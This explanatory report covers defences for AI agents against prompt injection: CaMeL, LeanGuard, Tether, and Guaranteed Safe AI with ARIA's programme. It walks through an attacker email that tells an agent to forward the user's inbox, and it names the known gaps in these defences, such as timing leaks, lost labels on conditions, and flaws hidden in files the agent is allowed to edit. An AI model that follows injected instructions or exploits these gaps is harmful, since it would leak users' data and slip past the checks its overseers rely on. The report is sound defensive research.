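A company that can't stop every prompt injection can still limit the damage a successful one does, much as seL4 stopped attackers who controlled Linux from affecting the flight of DARPA's helicopter. A language model can take the place of Linux in such a design. Ordinary software between the model and everything else controls which files the model can open, which messages it can send and which programs it can run, so even a successful injection can't make the model do anything that software doesn't allow.

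Security engineers call such software a reference monitor. It works only if every action passes through it and the model can't change it. It should also be small enough to prove correct, which is far easier than proving anything about the model's weights.

### How CaMeL handles a malicious email

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a design for agents that read text from strangers. In an ordinary agent, the user's request and a stranger's email reach the model as a single stream of text. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that no reliable method makes a model follow one part of the stream and ignore instructions in the other. CaMeL therefore uses two models: a planner that receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program, and a quarantined model that reads the untrusted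 text but has no tools.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about a meeting. The planner might write:

```
message = latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", message)
send_email(to = address, text = "We meet tomorrow at ten.")
```

The latest email, however, comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox to the attacker's address.

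1. The interpreter, the ordinary software that runs the plan, fetches the email and labels it untrusted. The planner never sees it.
2. The quarantined model reads the email and may be deceived by it. Since it can't forward anything, the worst it can do is return a wrong answer, such as the attacker's address instead of Bob's.
3. The interpreter labels the address untrusted as well, because it came from the email.
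4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a rule that allows email only to people the user already trusts. The attacker isn't one of them, so the interpreter asks the user for approval.

Willison had proposed the two-model design in 2023, but without labels or rules. It would have kept the inbox safe, but the reminder would have gone to the attacker.

CaMeL does not stop every attack. The rule accepts any trusted recipient, so a malicious email could divert the reminder to the wrong colleague. Users who get many approval requests may start to approve them without reading them. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that prompt injection was not fully solved, partly because someone has to write and maintain the rules.

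CaMeL's interpreter also has no proof. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) recommends writing one and describes leaks that the labels don't prevent. For example, if a secret number determines how many times a plan fetches a web page, the website's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.

Researchers later found that the interpreter can also miss a label when information passes through a condition. Suppose a plan sets a reply to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions an invoice. If the email doesn't mention one, the reply stays "no" and keeps its trusted label, even though the email determined the result.

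### Several agents working together

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that a group of agents can be insecure even if each one runs CaMeL. In the paper's example, a coordinating agent gets text from an agent that reads a database and passes it to an agent that sends messages. The messaging agent treats whatever the coordinator writes as its user's request, so an instruction an attacker hid in the database reaches the messaging agent's planner as trusted text. WPA2 had a similar gap between its two separately proved parts.

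The repair splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction, which must not depend on anything a tool returned, and a set of labelled values, which the receiving planner can refer to by name but can't read. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 hidden-instruction tests on each of five models. On average, the attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the repaired version.

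The tests used a fixed set of attacks, so the fact that none succeeded is weaker evidence than the reasoning behind the design. That reasoning assumes the interpreter never loses a label, which isn't yet true because the repaired version still has the earlier version's fault in handling conditions.

### Checks that come with a proof

Two systems from November 2026 add the missing proofs for part of the software. LeanGuard, which Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe, checks every tool call an agent proposes, such as a refund or a change to a booking. Its central rule is short:

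```
allow a call only if   at least one permit covers it
                 and   it meets every requirement that applies
                 and   no prohibition applies
                 and   no check ended in an error
```

Without the last line, missing information could be treated as permission. Requirements can also refer to earlier actions, so a shop can make the agent look up an order before changing it. LeanGuard records an approved call before running it, so an agent that retries after an unclear reply can't issue the same refund twice.

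Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that the checker allows a call only if the policy does. They then tested it with five models on simulated customer service. Without the checker, the agents made at least 33 forbidden changes in 1,390 runs, and with it they made none.

The proof doesn't show that the policy is right. An AI tool drafted the policies from the companies' written rules, and the researchers corrected them by hand. The proof also assumes that LeanGuard receives accurate information, including what the customer agreed to. In the experiments, another language model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

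*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder case, an agent that can run any command on a computer. The text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will do, so Tether first runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It then observes which files the command used and makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows them.

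Tether also tracks labels from one command to the next. An agent may upload a harmless report, but if it then copies a confidential inventory into the report, the report becomes confidential and Tether blocks the next upload, even though the command is the same.

Sistla and colleagues proved that their policy has seven properties for action sequences of any length, including that data labelled secret never reaches an outside computer. The proofs cover simplified actions such as "copy" and "upload", and assume that Tether correctly infers these from what the operating system reports. Security also depends on the operating system's kernel and the Lean runtime, where Claude found a buffer overflow in April.

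In recorded runs of coding and administration tasks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope. A monitor based on a language model caught 91.6% of them and stopped about twice as many harmless runs as Tether did. But Sistla and colleagues left out attacks that Tether can't represent, such as a malicious change to a file the agent is allowed to edit.

### The cost in usefulness

These protections make agents less useful, by amounts that vary widely with the task and the rules:

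| Design | Tasks | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on each agent | Looking after industrial equipment | 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks completed, or 13.4 with the two strongest models |
| CaMeL for agents that operate a screen | Everyday computer use | Keeps at most 57% of the performance of leading models |
| LeanGuard | Customer service | Completed tasks fall from 72.7% to 70.9%, which could be chance |
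| LeanGuard, allowing no changes to data | Seven kinds of application | Completed harmless tasks fall from 53.1% to 12.5% |
| Tether | Coding and administration | Stops 4.7% of harmless runs |

Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of office tasks with planted attacks. Its planner has to write the whole plan before it sees any data. If an ordinary agent opens a file and finds it needs another, it can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planner anticipated the need. Stronger models plan better, which probably explains why they lose less of their performance under CaMeL.

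Planning is hardest for an agent that works by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for plans on AgentDojo.

The guarantee is also weaker for these agents. An attacker can't add a step to the plan, but a fake cookie notice can trick the quarantined model into clicking on an advertisement. A rule about who may receive email has no equivalent here, because a click might close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

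LeanGuard's two results differ mainly because of the rules. In the stricter test, the agents had no permission to change anything, so they failed most tasks that required a change. Telecom tasks rarely required one, and the agents completed about 75% of the harmless ones with or without LeanGuard. LeanGuard cut the success rate of malicious requests made directly to these agents from 55.1% to 2.4%. An owner who can say exactly which actions a job requires may therefore get strong protection with little loss of useful work.

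### Guaranteed Safe AI

CaMeL and LeanGuard control actions on a computer, where people have already defined what a file or a payment is. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend guarantees to AI that acts in the physical world. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. Where the effects are uncertain, it should overestimate what could happen.
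- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. It may set a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out completely.
- A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

Consider an AI that controls the pump for a tank. The specification is that the tank never holds more than 100 litres. In the world model, water flows in and out at steady rates within each minute, and between two and five litres drain away. A gatekeeper, a program that checks each action before it takes effect, can apply one rule:

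```
h = litres in the tank now
u = litres the AI wants to add in the next minute

allow the action only if   h + u − 2 ≤ 100
```

The rule assumes that as little water as possible drains away. At 90 litres, for example, the AI may add up to 12. If the tank starts at or below the 100-litre limit, every permitted action keeps it there. The proof has the same form as the one for copy_name. It doesn't depend on how the AI chooses u, so it holds even if the AI is an enormous neural network or an attacker has taken it over.

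### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British research agency ARIA has put £59 million into this approach. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work in critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

In a November interview, ARIA (2025) said it was cancelling the part of the programme meant to train specialised AI, because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. It moved the £18 million set aside for this to tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems, partly because the plan had assumed that dangerous AI would stay out of public reach, and it had not.

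Ammann, who directs the Safeguarded AI programme, concedes in its revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by having AI agents produce verified software. ARIA's programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million and range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

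The change reflects a limit of every design in this section. A gatekeeper restrains an AI only if the AI's owner installs it. Within the limits of its proof, verified software resists attacks from any model, including one without a gatekeeper.

### Can anyone model the physical world?

Critics of guaranteed safety doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a verifier could use, and even complete rules would require accurate data about the starting conditions. A small error can matter. The theorem about the tank assumes that its sensor works, but if the sensor sticks at 50 litres, the gatekeeper will permit another 52 litres every minute, and the tank can exceed its limit in the second minute.

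Guarantees about biology are far harder to establish than guarantees about the software around a model. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, argues that some proposed guarantees would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't yet know what much of human DNA and RNA does.

Supporters can reply that a world model needs only enough detail to check the specification, and can overestimate the range of possible outcomes where it lacks detail. This works for the tank because even the worst outcome in that range is mild. For an unfamiliar molecule in a human body, a cautious model would have to allow for almost any effect, so the gatekeeper would block nearly everything. The approach therefore suits engineered systems whose parts people understand, such as pumps, power grids and aircraft controls.

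*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models from experience, in a form that a verifier can analyse. It cites methods that measure how far a learned model differs from reality. But a measurement made in ordinary conditions, like a reliability estimate from ordinary tests, may not hold once an attacker chooses the conditions.

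*Formal Verification is Overrated* also objects that verified tools can't compete with generally capable AI. Some researchers accept this loss of generality on purpose. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes some who restrict their agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

*Provably Safe AI*, a talk that makes the opposite case, suggests using AI to extract the procedure a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that a verifier can check. In its example, a network had learned to add numbers, and the extracted code came with a proof that it adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. But unlike addition, most of what people want from a language model has no exact specification. To deal with competition, the talk proposes making it illegal to release general AI without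 a numerical limit on its risk.

### Harm through permitted text

A monitor that controls an agent's actions can't prevent harm caused by what the agent says. A doctor, for example, can read bad advice and act on it even if every tool call was correct. In the stricter test of LeanGuard, attacks that tried to make the agent say something harmful to a customer still succeeded 30.2% of the time in customer service and travel, compared with 41.0% without the checker. Several kinds of attack on medical agents also kept working, including some that altered a diagnosis or made the agent ignore a patient's allergies.

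One remedy is to restrict the model's output. If a model can only choose among 20 replies that a person has approved, it can't write instructions for a weapon. But it can still choose the wrong reply, and it is no longer a general assistant. A model that writes free text needs filters and monitors, which attackers keep getting past. When these fail, a monitor on the model's actions still limits what an attacker gains.

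Code is a more hopeful case. A monitor can't tell whether an agent has hidden a flaw in a file it is allowed to edit, but the owner can require a proof that each change meets its specification, without relying on the agent's honesty. ARIA now funds essentially this approach, which works only as well as people can write specifications. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will have to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions.

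### What a proof can and cannot establish

Sistla and colleagues proved versions of several of the properties in the left-hand column. Each proof assumes that every action passes through the monitor and that the trusted computing base works.

| A proof can establish that | It can't establish that |
|---|---|
| the agent never reads a file labelled secret | someone labelled every secret file |
| secret data never reaches an outside computer through a monitored channel | nothing leaks through timing or the number of requests |
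| the agent contacts only approved computers | the approved computers are honest |
| protected system files stay unchanged | changes to other files do what the user wanted |
| the agent gains no new privileges after reading untrusted text | the text doesn't deceive the model |
| untrusted text can't add a step to the plan | untrusted text can't affect which planned step runs |
| no payment goes out without a recorded confirmation of the amount and recipient | the customer understood what they confirmed |
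| the agent stops after a fixed number of steps | it has finished the task correctly |
| a machine stays within its limits in the world model | the real machine behaves like the model |
| every answer comes from an approved list | the chosen answer is true or harmless |
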